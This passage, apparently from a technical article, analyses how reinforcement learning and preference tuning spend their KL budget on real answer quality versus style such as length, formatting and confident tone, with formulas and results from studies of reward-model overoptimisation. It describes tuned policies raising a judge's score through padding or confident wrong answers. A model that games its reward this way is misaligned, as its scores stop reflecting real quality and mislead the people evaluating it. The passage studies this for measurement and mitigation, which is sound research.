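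Most of the individual changes were modest. At positions where the token probabilities had clearly changed, the DAPO model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time, and only about 5 percent of these tokens had a probability below 1 percent in the base model. The models also diverged more towards the end of an answer, which the team connects with answer formatting and stopping, so some of the changes probably had little to do with reasoning.

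*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* compares reinforcement learning with imitation on the same 47,000 maths problems, starting both from Qwen3-14B-Base. For reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded correct final answers and used no KL penalty. For imitation, they used a larger model's solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. For imitation, the table shows the version trained on solutions without extended reasoning. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a required format.

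| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | IFEval accuracy | KL on MATH-500 | KL on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.4% | 69.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 70.0% | 0.084 | 0.019 |
| Imitation | 77.2% | 41.4% | 0.372 | 0.283 |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than imitation did, with less than a quarter of the KL. Imitation changed the model almost as much on IFEval as on maths, and made it much worse at following instructions.

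The reported KL values are too small to be totals per response. Going from 60.4 to 87.8 percent takes at least 0.18 nats per response, more than twice the reported 0.084. The paper doesn't state the unit, but it is most likely an average per token. At 0.084 nats per token, a 500-token solution would come to 42 nats. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning wastes less KL than imitation, but it doesn't show that the gain itself used little KL.

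One reason for the difference is that imitation has to reproduce the teacher's wording as well as its answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes imitation as minimising KL(target ‖ policy) and reinforcement learning as minimising KL(policy ‖ target). The first objective heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the target produces.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reach the minimum either. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that it favours solutions close to the original model even without a KL penalty. They also built a small test in which a network labels pictures of digits, and any even digit counts as correct for an even picture. For this problem they could calculate the labelling with the lowest KL among all that are always correct. A network trained to imitate that labelling forgot less of an earlier task than one trained by reinforcement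 learning. So imitation uses little KL when its target does. (They measured KL from the reference to the policy, so their values aren't comparable with $\ln(1/p)$.)

### When quality takes no more KL than style

If correct answers and bold text start out equally rare, making either one common takes the same KL. For some of the earlier style changes, the table gives the starting accuracy at which making every answer correct would take the same KL as the style change.

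| Change in style | Nats | Starting accuracy with the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling length, exponential distribution | 0.31 | 73% |
| Bold text from 30% to 90% of answers | 0.79 | 45% |
| Doubling length, log-normal with log-spread 0.4 | 1.5 | 22% |
| Bold text from 1% to 90% of answers | 3.8 | 2% |
| Doubling length, log-normal with spread 23% of mean | 4.7 | 1% |

Raising a model's success rate on a problem from one in four to 100% can take less KL than doubling the length of its answers in the third row. Changing style clearly takes less KL than improving quality when correct answers are very rare, or when length already varies widely between answers. Many useful improvements fall outside both cases, especially on questions the model sometimes gets right.

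If the real quality and the length of rated answers both follow bell curves, raising the average of either by one standard deviation takes the same KL. Raising the score through quality then takes more KL than raising it equally through length only if the judge gives fewer points for one standard deviation of quality than for one of length.

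## Measuring how the budget is divided between style and quality

Optimising a policy against a score can make its answers better and also change their style, for example by making them longer. The share of the KL that goes to quality or to style depends mainly on how much each contributes to the variation in score among the reference policy's answers. If both are normally distributed, a short calculation gives the exact shares.

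### A score with two parts

Suppose the judge's score for a response is

$$r = q + b\,s,$$

where $q$ is real quality in points, $s$ is a style feature such as length, and $b$ is the number of points the judge gives per unit of $s$. Among the reference policy's responses to one prompt, $q$ and $s$ vary independently and follow bell curves with spreads $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_s$.

The exponential tilt's factor $e^{\lambda r}$ equals $e^{\lambda q}$ times $e^{\lambda b s}$. Since $q$ and $s$ start out independent, the tilt reweights each as if the other were absent. The earlier result for a bell curve then applies twice. Quality rises by $\lambda\sigma_q^2$ points at a KL of $\lambda^2\sigma_q^2/2$. Style adds $\lambda b^2\sigma_s^2$ points at a KL of $\lambda^2 b^2\sigma_s^2/2$. Style's share of the score gain and its share of the KL are therefore the same number:

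$$\rho = \frac{b^2\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_q^2 + b^2\sigma_s^2}.$$

At a total KL of $K$, $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{2K}$ divided by the spread of the score, so the rise in quality is

$$\lambda\sigma_q^2 = \sigma_q\sqrt{2K}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

An optimiser that ignored style could raise quality by $\sigma_q\sqrt{2K}$. The factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is the fraction of that gain left when the judge also rewards style.

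The table shows this calculation for two policies at 2 nats. The policies differ only in their spread of quality; the judge and the spread of style are the same for both, with $b\sigma_s = 0.5$ points.

| | $\sigma_q = 1$ | $\sigma_q = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Style's share, $\rho$ | 20% | 74% |
| Nats used on quality | 1.60 | 0.53 |
| Nats used on style | 0.40 | 1.47 |
| Points gained through quality | 1.79 | 0.31 |
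| Points gained through style | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Quality gain if all 2 nats went to quality | 2.00 | 0.60 |

The quality gain is proportional to the square root of quality's share of the KL, so giving style a 20 percent share reduces the gain by only 11 percent, while a 74 percent share roughly halves it. If a policy's answers to a prompt are all about equally good, most of its KL will go to style, even under a judge that does not harm a policy whose answers vary more in quality.

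The tilt divides the KL so that one more point of score takes the same number of nats through either feature. The earlier formula $g/\sigma^2$ gives that rate in the first column as 1.79/1 for quality and 0.45/0.25 for style, or 1.79 nats per point in both cases. The total gain of 2.24 points would take 2.5 nats through quality alone and 10 through style alone, but it takes only 2 through both together. Any given gain takes more KL through style than through quality here, but style still accounts for a fifth of the KL because the first small gain through any feature takes almost none.

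The share $\rho$ doesn't depend on $K$, so the model predicts the same division at every budget. Best-of-n also divides the score gain this way, because it selects on the score alone and, on average, a fraction $1-\rho$ of any score difference comes from quality. With the first column's numbers, best-of-16 gains 1.58 points of quality and 0.40 of style.

### When quality and style are correlated

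Longer answers are often more complete, so independence is a strong assumption. Let $c$ be the correlation between $q$ and $s$ among responses to one prompt. The tilt moves every feature by $\lambda$ times its covariance with the score, which makes the rise in quality

$$\lambda\left(\sigma_q^2 + c\,b\,\sigma_q\sigma_s\right).$$

This equals $\sigma_q\sqrt{2K}$ times the correlation between quality and score, which takes the place of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

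For the policy with $\sigma_q = 1$, a correlation of 0.5 between quality and length raises the quality gain at 2 nats from 1.79 to 1.89 points, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 1.73. In the negative case, length doesn't change, because the points for length exactly offset the tendency of better answers to be short. The policy with $\sigma_q = 0.3$ is more sensitive to the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 raises its quality gain from 0.31 to 0.47, and one of −0.5 lowers it to 0.07. When the correlation is below −0.6, quality falls from the start, even though the judge gives points for it.

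When the features are correlated, the KL no longer splits into a part for quality and a part for style. The KL between the old and new length distributions is $K$ times the squared correlation between length and score, and the same holds for quality. For the first policy with $c = 0.5$, the KL is 1.14 nats for length and 1.79 for quality. These add up to more than the total of 2 nats because some changes count as both.

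When $q$ and $s$ are independent, the squared correlation between style and score equals $\rho$. One can therefore estimate length's share before any tuning by drawing several responses per prompt from the reference policy, scoring them, and squaring the within-prompt correlation between length and score.

That correlation predicts how far length will move, but it doesn't show that length itself raises the score. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured an attribute's effect on the score by having GPT-4o rewrite responses to change that attribute, then rewrite them again to change it back. They compared the scores of the two rewrites so that incidental edits, such as corrected typos, would cancel out. In a check with a known answer, they scored film reviews with a sentiment classifier and selected the reviews to make length increasingly correlated with positive sentiment.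 As the correlation grew, a direct comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, the direct comparison also gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite.

Both figures are useful. If long answers score well only because they are more accurate, the tilt will still lengthen answers, as the correlation predicts, but it would be a mistake to count the resulting gain as padding.

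### What to measure on a tuned policy

The simplest estimate of length's share is its feature KL (the KL between the two policies' length distributions) divided by the total KL. This ratio is too low when the total includes drift that didn't raise the score. In the earlier example, length accounted for 1.5 of the 12.7 nats, or 12 percent, but it could account for as much as 48 percent of the 3.1 nats needed to achieve the gain in score.

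Another method looks at the score instead of the KL. Sort responses from both policies into narrow bins by length. Let $p_k$ and $p'_k$ be the shares of reference and tuned responses in bin $k$, and $r_k$ and $r'_k$ their mean scores. The total gain is then exactly

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k+p'_k}{2}\,(r'_k - r_k) \;+\; \sum_k (p'_k-p_k)\,\frac{r_k+r'_k}{2}.$$

The left sum is the gain from answers that score higher than reference answers in the same length bin, and the right sum is the gain from moving answers between bins. Suppose 70 percent of the reference policy's answers are short, with a mean score of 1.0, and the rest are long, with a mean score of 2.0. After tuning, 30 percent are short, with a mean of 1.2, and 70 percent are long, with a mean of 2.2. The overall mean rises from 1.3 to 1.9. Higher scores within bins account for 0.2 of that 0.6 gain, and the shift toward long answers accounts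 for 0.4.

In the two-feature model with independent features, the within-bin share is $1-\rho$. With correlated features, it is one minus the squared correlation between length and score, so any quality that comes with length is attributed to length. For the policy with $\sigma_q = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the within-bin share is 43 percent, although quality supplies 71 percent of the gain. The within-bin share can also overstate quality's contribution, because bold text, a confident tone and the judge's random mistakes all raise the score within a length bin.

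Pooling prompts is misleading here, as it is for feature KL, so the bins should compare answers to the same prompt, or at least adjust for each prompt's average. Length should be measured only on the text the judge is given. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open reasoning model, describes outputs that grew rapidly during preference training, mostly in the reasoning before the answer. The judge was given only the final answer, so it can't have directly rewarded the growth in reasoning as style.

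The third check is a control that trains the same policy on a reward that depends only on length. If this policy scores as well on an independent evaluation as the one trained on the judge, the evaluation gives no evidence that the policy learned anything from the judge except length. A control that takes less compute is to sample n responses and keep the longest. If length and quality are unrelated, this leaves quality unchanged.

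### Three datasets in 2023

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied both the bins and the length-only reward to policies built on Llama-7B. They trained judges on three sets of preferences, then tuned a policy against each judge with PPO and a KL penalty of 0.04. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long-form answers. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers, ranked by StackExchange votes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies, in which the worse reply came from a prompt asking for an unhelpful one.

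Answers became longer in all three settings. The researchers sorted them by length into 20-token bins and weighted each bin by its number of responses from the two policies combined. In two settings the old and new lengths barely overlapped, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the penalty tripled to 0.12. They also measured the correlation between length and score among eight responses to the same prompt. The last column is one minus the square of that correlation, which is the within-bin share that the two-feature model predicts.

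| Dataset | Mean length in tokens | Within-bin share of gain | Same, penalty tripled | Length–score correlation | Predicted within-bin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 15% | 0.72 | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 57% | 0.55 | 70% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 19% | 0.67 | 55% |

On WebGPT and RLCD, most of the gain in score came from longer answers. The model gets the order of the datasets right but predicts too much within-bin gain everywhere, including in the runs with a stronger penalty, where the lengths overlapped more. Pooling prompts in the bins may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that PPO finds it easier to lengthen answers than to make the other changes the judge would reward, whereas the tilt has no such difficulty. (Stack answers were already close to the length limit, which left less room to gain through length.)

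For the length-only control, Singhal and colleagues replaced the judge with the reward $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, which is highest at a target length $L$ of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They also sampled eight responses from the reference policy and kept the longest. A panel of twelve simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared 500 answers from each policy with the reference policy's answers. The table gives win rates, with mean lengths in brackets.

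| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned judge | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did as well as the learned judge in every setting, within the noise of 500 comparisons. This doesn't show that all the improvement came from padding. Choosing the longest answer had little effect on WebGPT and RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-only policy, so the simulated annotators were not judging by length alone.

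The exact tilt toward a length reward can't account for this, because it changes how often each length occurs but not the mix of answers at each length. The same is true of keeping the longest of eight answers. The extra 8 points on WebGPT and 12 on RLCD must therefore come mostly from changes among answers of similar length, for which the reward gave no points. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty pushed the policy toward more descriptive answers by discouraging repetitive text. The weak results without a penalty fit that explanation, at least on WebGPT and RLCD.

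The longest-of-eight figures also allow a rough estimate of how much KL the lengthening took. The largest of eight draws from a normal distribution averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so lengths had a standard deviation of about 29 tokens on WebGPT and 41 on RLCD. PPO's extra 130 tokens on WebGPT then needed about 10 nats, or 3.6 if lengths had an exponential tail. The extra 35 tokens on RLCD needed less than 0.4 under either assumption. Lengthening took much more KL on WebGPT than on RLCD, yet it produced most of the gain in both. On WebGPT, PPO apparently had few other ways to raise the judge's score. The judge matched the human choice on 61.5 percent of held-out pairs, and always picking the longer answer would have matched it on 55.7 percent.

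Changes to PPO, such as penalising length or leaving out long responses, generally shortened answers but also lowered the score, and several runs did not improve it at all. Changing the preference data had larger effects. Balancing the pairs by length cut the length–score correlation on WebGPT from 0.72 to −0.13, but the judge's accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, little better than chance. On RLCD the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. The best result was on Stack, where a policy trained on the balanced judge wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the reference policy's, and beat the standard PPO policy 57 percent of the time.

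Not every judge gives longer answers higher scores. In the same paper, a judge trained on harmlessness comparisons had a correlation of about −0.3 between answer length and score, and PPO against it didn't lengthen answers.

### DPO at different budgets and model sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked at how the dependence on length changes with the KL budget. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's loss function with a quadratic loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They trained with each method at seven KL penalty strengths, for one pass through the data. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

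For all three methods, win rates rose with KL and then fell. With weak penalties, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the data, and further training increased the KL while making the summaries worse. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones at the same penalty settings and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less, and under IPO little or not at all. Win rates also rose and then fell in a smaller set of runs with Gemma2-2b on dialogue data.

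The two-feature model can't produce this hump, because with independent features its quality gain keeps growing as $\sqrt{K}$ at any budget. Explaining the decline requires another assumption, such as that quality levels off while style keeps raising the reward.

DPO has no separate reward model. Its implicit reward is the log ratio $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of a response, multiplied by the penalty strength. To measure how much of this reward depended on length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries from each checkpoint and fitted a straight line predicting log ratio from length. They recorded $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in log ratio that the line explains. Length explained more of the variation at small KL budgets than at large ones, and far more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger models. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesise that a model with limited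 capacity or a limited KL budget relies more on simple features.

They also tested a length-corrected version of DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It won more often once the comparison allowed for length, but its win rate still rose and then fell, and at low KL it did worse than ordinary DPO. In the two-feature model with independent features, removing the reward for style would raise quality at every budget. The poor result at low KL suggests that length and quality were correlated here, which is plausible because a longer summary can cover more of the post. GPT-4 may also simply have preferred longer summaries.

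### Does style's share stay constant?

Under the tilt, a response's log ratio is $\lambda r$ minus a constant, so the fraction of its variation that length explains is the squared correlation between length and the score $r$. In the two-feature model, this fraction is the same at every KL. Rafailov and colleagues found that it falls as the budget grows, so at least one of the model's assumptions fails in their experiment.

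One possible explanation is that DPO's log ratio is a sum over tokens. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) points out that a longer response can therefore get a larger implicit reward just by having more terms. This probably contributes to the overall dependence on length, but it seems to predict the wrong trend. If every token adds the same KL on average, with independent noise whose variance is twice that KL (as is roughly true for small changes), then for answers averaging 40 tokens with a standard deviation of 10, length would explain about 4 percent of the variance in the log ratio at 0.03 nats per token and 27 percent at 0.3. This share rises with KL, whereas in the experiment it fell.

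A style feature with a maximum fits the fall in style's share better. Suppose the judge gives one point for bold text, which 30 percent of reference answers contain, and quality has a spread of 0.3 points. Under the tilt, bold text supplies 72 percent of the score gain at 0.04 nats, 69 percent at 1.2 nats and 44 percent at 5.7 nats. By then nearly every answer has bold text, so further gains have to come from quality. Length can behave similarly when answers approach a length limit or the judge stops rewarding extra words.

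Another explanation is that a network in the middle of training may have learned an easy feature before a hard one, whereas the tilt describes the best policy for a given KL. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, saw something like this in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once with a reward for correct answers and once with a reward that only checked whether the answer was in a valid mathematical format. The two runs improved together for the first 15 or so steps, which produced about 85 percent of the total gain. The format-only run then stayed flat for more than 100 steps.

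Their final results resemble those of the length-only control. Average accuracy on three benchmarks started at 36.6 percent and reached 53.0 with the correctness reward, 51.6 with the format reward, and 56.8 with a reward for format and moderate length. Format mattered less for a Llama-based model, which went from 18.7 to 38.7 percent with the correctness reward but only to 30.4 with format alone. In this setting, however, a grader can't mark an unreadable answer correct, so better format is partly a real improvement. The comparison also counts training steps, which are a poor measure of KL.

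DPO has another problem that the tilt doesn't. Its loss depends only on the responses in the preference data, so many different policies can minimise it. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where the data contain one preference for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that splits evenly between A and B minimises the loss, but so does one that always gives the third response, which appears in no comparison. In a small simulated version of text generation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The KL from this shift belongs to neither style nor quality, and it can grow with the budget.

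The PPO results from 2023 don't settle whether the within-bin share is constant. If it were, tripling the penalty would reduce the KL and leave the share unchanged. Instead, the share rose from 2 to 15 percent on WebGPT and from 53 to 57 percent on Stack, and fell from 27 to 19 percent on RLCD. A constant $\rho$ is a reasonable first guess for a policy that hasn't been tuned, but measuring the share at several checkpoints is better than extrapolating from one.

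### Results with newer judges

Recent reward models prefer length much less strongly than the 2023 judges did. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For school maths problems, they paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer that was either 171 words long or padded to 477. The older model preferred the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models rejected the correct answer more often when it was padded, possibly because their developers overcorrected when curating the training data against length bias.

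They also drew 64 responses to each of 512 chat prompts. Within a prompt, the absolute correlation between length and score averaged 0.10 across the five judges. Squaring it gives length a share of about 1 percent, compared with 30 to 52 percent for the judges of Singhal and colleagues. Pooling prompts would hide this drop, since one of the newest judges still had a rank correlation of 0.27 between length and score across a broad benchmark.

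Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same judge, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, in *Where and What to Reward?* to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 chat prompts, using PPO with no KL penalty. The median answer on a standard chat benchmark grew only from 668 to 729 tokens. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the win rate rose from 26.5 to 79.4 percent. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the final figure to 77.0 percent. A model trained only on maths answers scored 64.2 percent, or 62.8 after the same adjustment. Style therefore accounts for about 1 point of the 15-point gap between the two models. The chat-trained model's accuracy on maths problems also rose, from 71.6 to 79.2 percent, although few of its training prompts involved maths.

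Checkpoints from this run show that length can matter more at one stage of training than at another. Between the fifth and tenth passes through the prompts, the raw win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose by 11.9 points, from 46.5 to 58.4 percent, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 2.7. Over the next five passes, the raw rate rose by 10.4 points and the length-controlled rate by 16.1. A run that mixed chat and maths prompts showed a similar pattern, with raw gains of 10.4 and then 14.7 points and length-controlled gains of 3.2 and then 11.5. These are single runs, and each win rate has some noise. The results don't fit a constant split between style and quality, or the idea that style always comes first, since most of the improvement in the first five passes remained after controlling for length.

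Severe lengthening still happens with other judges and training methods. In the Qwen3-8B run described earlier, ordinary GRPO doubled the length of answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also reports a run that rescaled the reward according to length. That run raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8, while average length went from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Answers grew at first, then shrank as the score levelled off. The large gain evidently did not require longer answers, though part of it may have come from formatting and tone rather than content.

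Style as a whole may take a large share of the budget even when length takes a small one. All five judges that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. Adding such an expression to the correct answer lowered the judges' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. If an analyst sorts responses only by length, any reward a policy gains from a more confident tone would appear as a gain within bins, and the analyst could easily mistake it for quality.

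## Finding the budget at which more score stops buying quality

Three different KL budgets can mark the point at which optimisation has gone too far.

- The share crossover is the budget beyond which style supplies more of each further point of score than quality does. Answers are still improving when a policy passes it.
- The gold peak is the budget at which gold reward is highest.
- The break-even point is the budget at which gold reward has fallen back to the reference policy's level, so that tuning has raised the score and nothing else.

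If a policy at first gains score mostly through quality but ends up worse than the reference policy, it passes them in this order, because quality's share of each additional point of score must fall below one half before it reaches zero.

The previous section's two-feature model, with independent normal distributions for quality and style, has none of the three, because style's share never changes and quality never stops growing. Gao and colleagues proved a similar result for random errors. If the score is gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and gold reward is also normal, then the average gold reward of responses with a given score rises linearly with that score. Such noise wastes part of the budget but can't make answers worse. A stopping point requires something else, such as a limit on how good answers can get, a judge that misjudges unfamiliar answers, or errors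 with heavy tails.

### When quality runs out

Suppose the judge gives 2 points for a correct answer, and the reference policy answers correctly 30 percent of the time. The judge also gives points for style. These points are independent of correctness and follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.5 points.

As the exponential tilt's $\lambda$ increases, each part of the score rises at a rate equal to its current variance. For correctness that is $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the current accuracy. For style it is 0.25 throughout. At the start the rates are 0.84 and 0.25, so correctness supplies 77 percent of the early gain. Its rate climbs to 1 at 50 percent accuracy and then shrinks, because few wrong answers remain to replace. The share crossover comes when

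$$4q(1-q) = 0.25, \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.75}}{2} = 0.933.$$

Going from 30 to 93.3 percent correct raises the log-odds by 3.48. The tilt adds $2\lambda$ to the log-odds, so $\lambda$ is 1.74. The pass/fail formula then gives a KL divergence of 0.90 nats for correctness, and $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ gives 0.38 for style, for a total of 1.28 nats. Best-of-9 has about the same KL divergence, 1.31 nats, and picks a correct answer roughly 96 percent of the time.

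By the crossover at 1.28 nats, correctness has added 1.27 points and style 0.44. From there to 4 nats, correctness adds only another 0.13 points and style adds 0.75. Style's total doesn't reach correctness's until about 5.1 nats.

Accuracy never falls in this example, so there is no gold peak and no break-even point. If the style is harmless, stopping at the crossover would be a mistake, because accuracy reaches 98.8 percent at 2 nats. The crossover is better used as the point to start checking what the extra score consists of.

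The location of the crossover depends on the spread of style:

| Spread of style in points | Accuracy at the crossover | KL at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 1.28 |
| 0.75 | 83% | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 72% | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | style leads from the start | 0 |

Halving the spread from 0.5 to 0.25 hardly changes the KL, because the extra accuracy takes more nats while style takes fewer. Doubling it to 1 removes the useful range. Style then has a constant rate of 1, while the rate for correctness starts at 0.84, rises to 1 at 50 percent accuracy, where the KL is 0.18 nats, and then falls.

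### When the judge goes wrong at high scores

Gold reward falls only if the optimiser favours answers that are worse. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly when a policy moves away from the kind of answers its judge was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge's score may keep rising with length even after extra words stop helping.

A small model shows how this produces a peak. Let $z$ be a response's score in spreads above the reference policy's mean, and let the average gold reward of responses with score $z$ be $az - bz^2$. With bell-curve scores, the tilt moves the mean of $z$ to $\sqrt{2K}$ and leaves its width alone, so the average of $z^2$ goes from 1 to $1+2K$. The gain in gold reward is therefore

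$$a\sqrt{2K} - 2bK.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, gold reward rises with the score up to 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and only 0.6 percent of the reference policy's responses score higher than that. Someone comparing the judge with human ratings on ordinary answers would therefore see little wrong. But under optimization, gold reward peaks at a KL of 3.1 nats and falls back to the reference policy's level at 12.5 nats.

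Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that the same form, $A\sqrt{K} + BK$, holds for small $K$ without assuming a bell curve or a quadratic. If $J$ is gold reward measured from its mean and $Z$ is the standardised score, then under the reference policy

$$A = \sqrt2\,\mathbb{E}[JZ], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[JZ^2] - \tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}[JZ]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3].$$

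$A$ and $B$ can both be estimated from human ratings of reference responses, before any tuning. In tests on four sets of rated summaries, translations and stories, estimates from 30 percent of the items were used to predict the gain on the rest. Including $B$ reduced the average error by 6 to 34 percent, though the smallest reduction could be due to chance. Those figures are for a KL of 0.10 nats or less, and further tests on two of the sets went only up to 0.20 nats, about what best-of-2 uses. A negative $B$ shows only that the gain is slowing near the reference policy, so it can't locate a peak several nats away.

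They also give an exact expression for the slope at any KL along the tilt:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[J]}{dK} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(J, r)}{\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)}.$$

The covariance and variance are computed over the tilted policy's own responses, so gold reward peaks when score and quality are no longer correlated among those responses. In the quadratic example, the covariance with $z$ is $a - 2b\sqrt{2K}$, which is zero at 3.1 nats, as expected.

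### Heavy-tailed errors

A few responses with extremely high scores can make KL an unreliable guide to quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as real quality plus an error. They prove that if the error's probability falls off more slowly than any exponential, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high mean score at a KL arbitrarily close to zero while giving answers no better than the reference policy's.

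Suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such a response one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, gains more than a point on average with a KL of 0.013 nats. A policy that instead gives a response scoring above a million, one time in a million, gains as much with a KL of 0.00003 nats. A limit on KL can't rule out changes this small.

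Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit if the errors instead have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has light tails but no maximum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that as a measure increases, its correlation with the goal behind it fades very slowly when the errors are normal, but can turn negative when they follow a power law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that when the error depends on the goal, the form of this dependence matters as well as the tails.

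Best-of-n is less exposed because it can make a response at most n times as likely. Raising a one-in-a-billion response to one in a thousand would take at least a million draws, which corresponds to a KL of about 12.8 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the mean score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of $\ln n$.

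But heavy tails are probably not the usual reason for a gold peak. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences to which this model gave extreme scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the mean score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

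They suspect that gold reward falls because the judge's errors depend on quality. In an example based on one of theirs, quality has a spread of 1, and the judge makes large errors only on answers within 1 of average quality. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, very high scores come almost entirely from middling answers that the judge overrates. Average quality therefore can't rise by more than about 1, however strong the optimisation.

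### The peaks that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of the gold peak in 2022. Their policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of responses, labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised against each judge with best-of-n and with PPO, without a KL penalty. They set the initial policy's gold reward to zero and scaled gold reward to a variance of 1.

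With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas described the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d).$$

The coefficients differ between the methods and between judges. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several rather than deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small KL.

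The judge's score was harder to model than the gold reward. A straight line in $d$ fitted the best-of-n scores poorly, and for both methods the fitted curves underestimated the score at higher KL. Developers would most like to forecast the difference between the score and the gold reward, which is therefore less predictable than the gold reward alone.

Setting the derivative of the best-of-n formula to zero gives $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the gold peak is at

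$$\mathrm{KL} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (The paper labels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the value of $d$ at the maximum.) The gain returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL. If the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, break-even is at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. Hardly anyone using best-of-n will get that far.

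For RL the derivative is $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$, so the peak is at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Break-even is at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta$, where the distance is $e$ times its value at the peak and the KL is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value there. A run that peaks at 30 nats of KL would break even at about 220.

Both curves are fairly flat around the peak. The table gives the gain as a share of its maximum.

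| KL relative to the peak | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal KL loses less quality than going to double it, so stopping early is safer when the ideal KL is uncertain.

Gold reward peaked at a higher KL with larger judges. For RL, a single $\alpha$ fitted judges of every size, while $\beta$ fell as the judge grew. The KL at the peak is very sensitive to $\alpha/\beta$, rising from 7.4 to 20 nats when the ratio goes from 2 to 2.5. More preference data also raised gold reward, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

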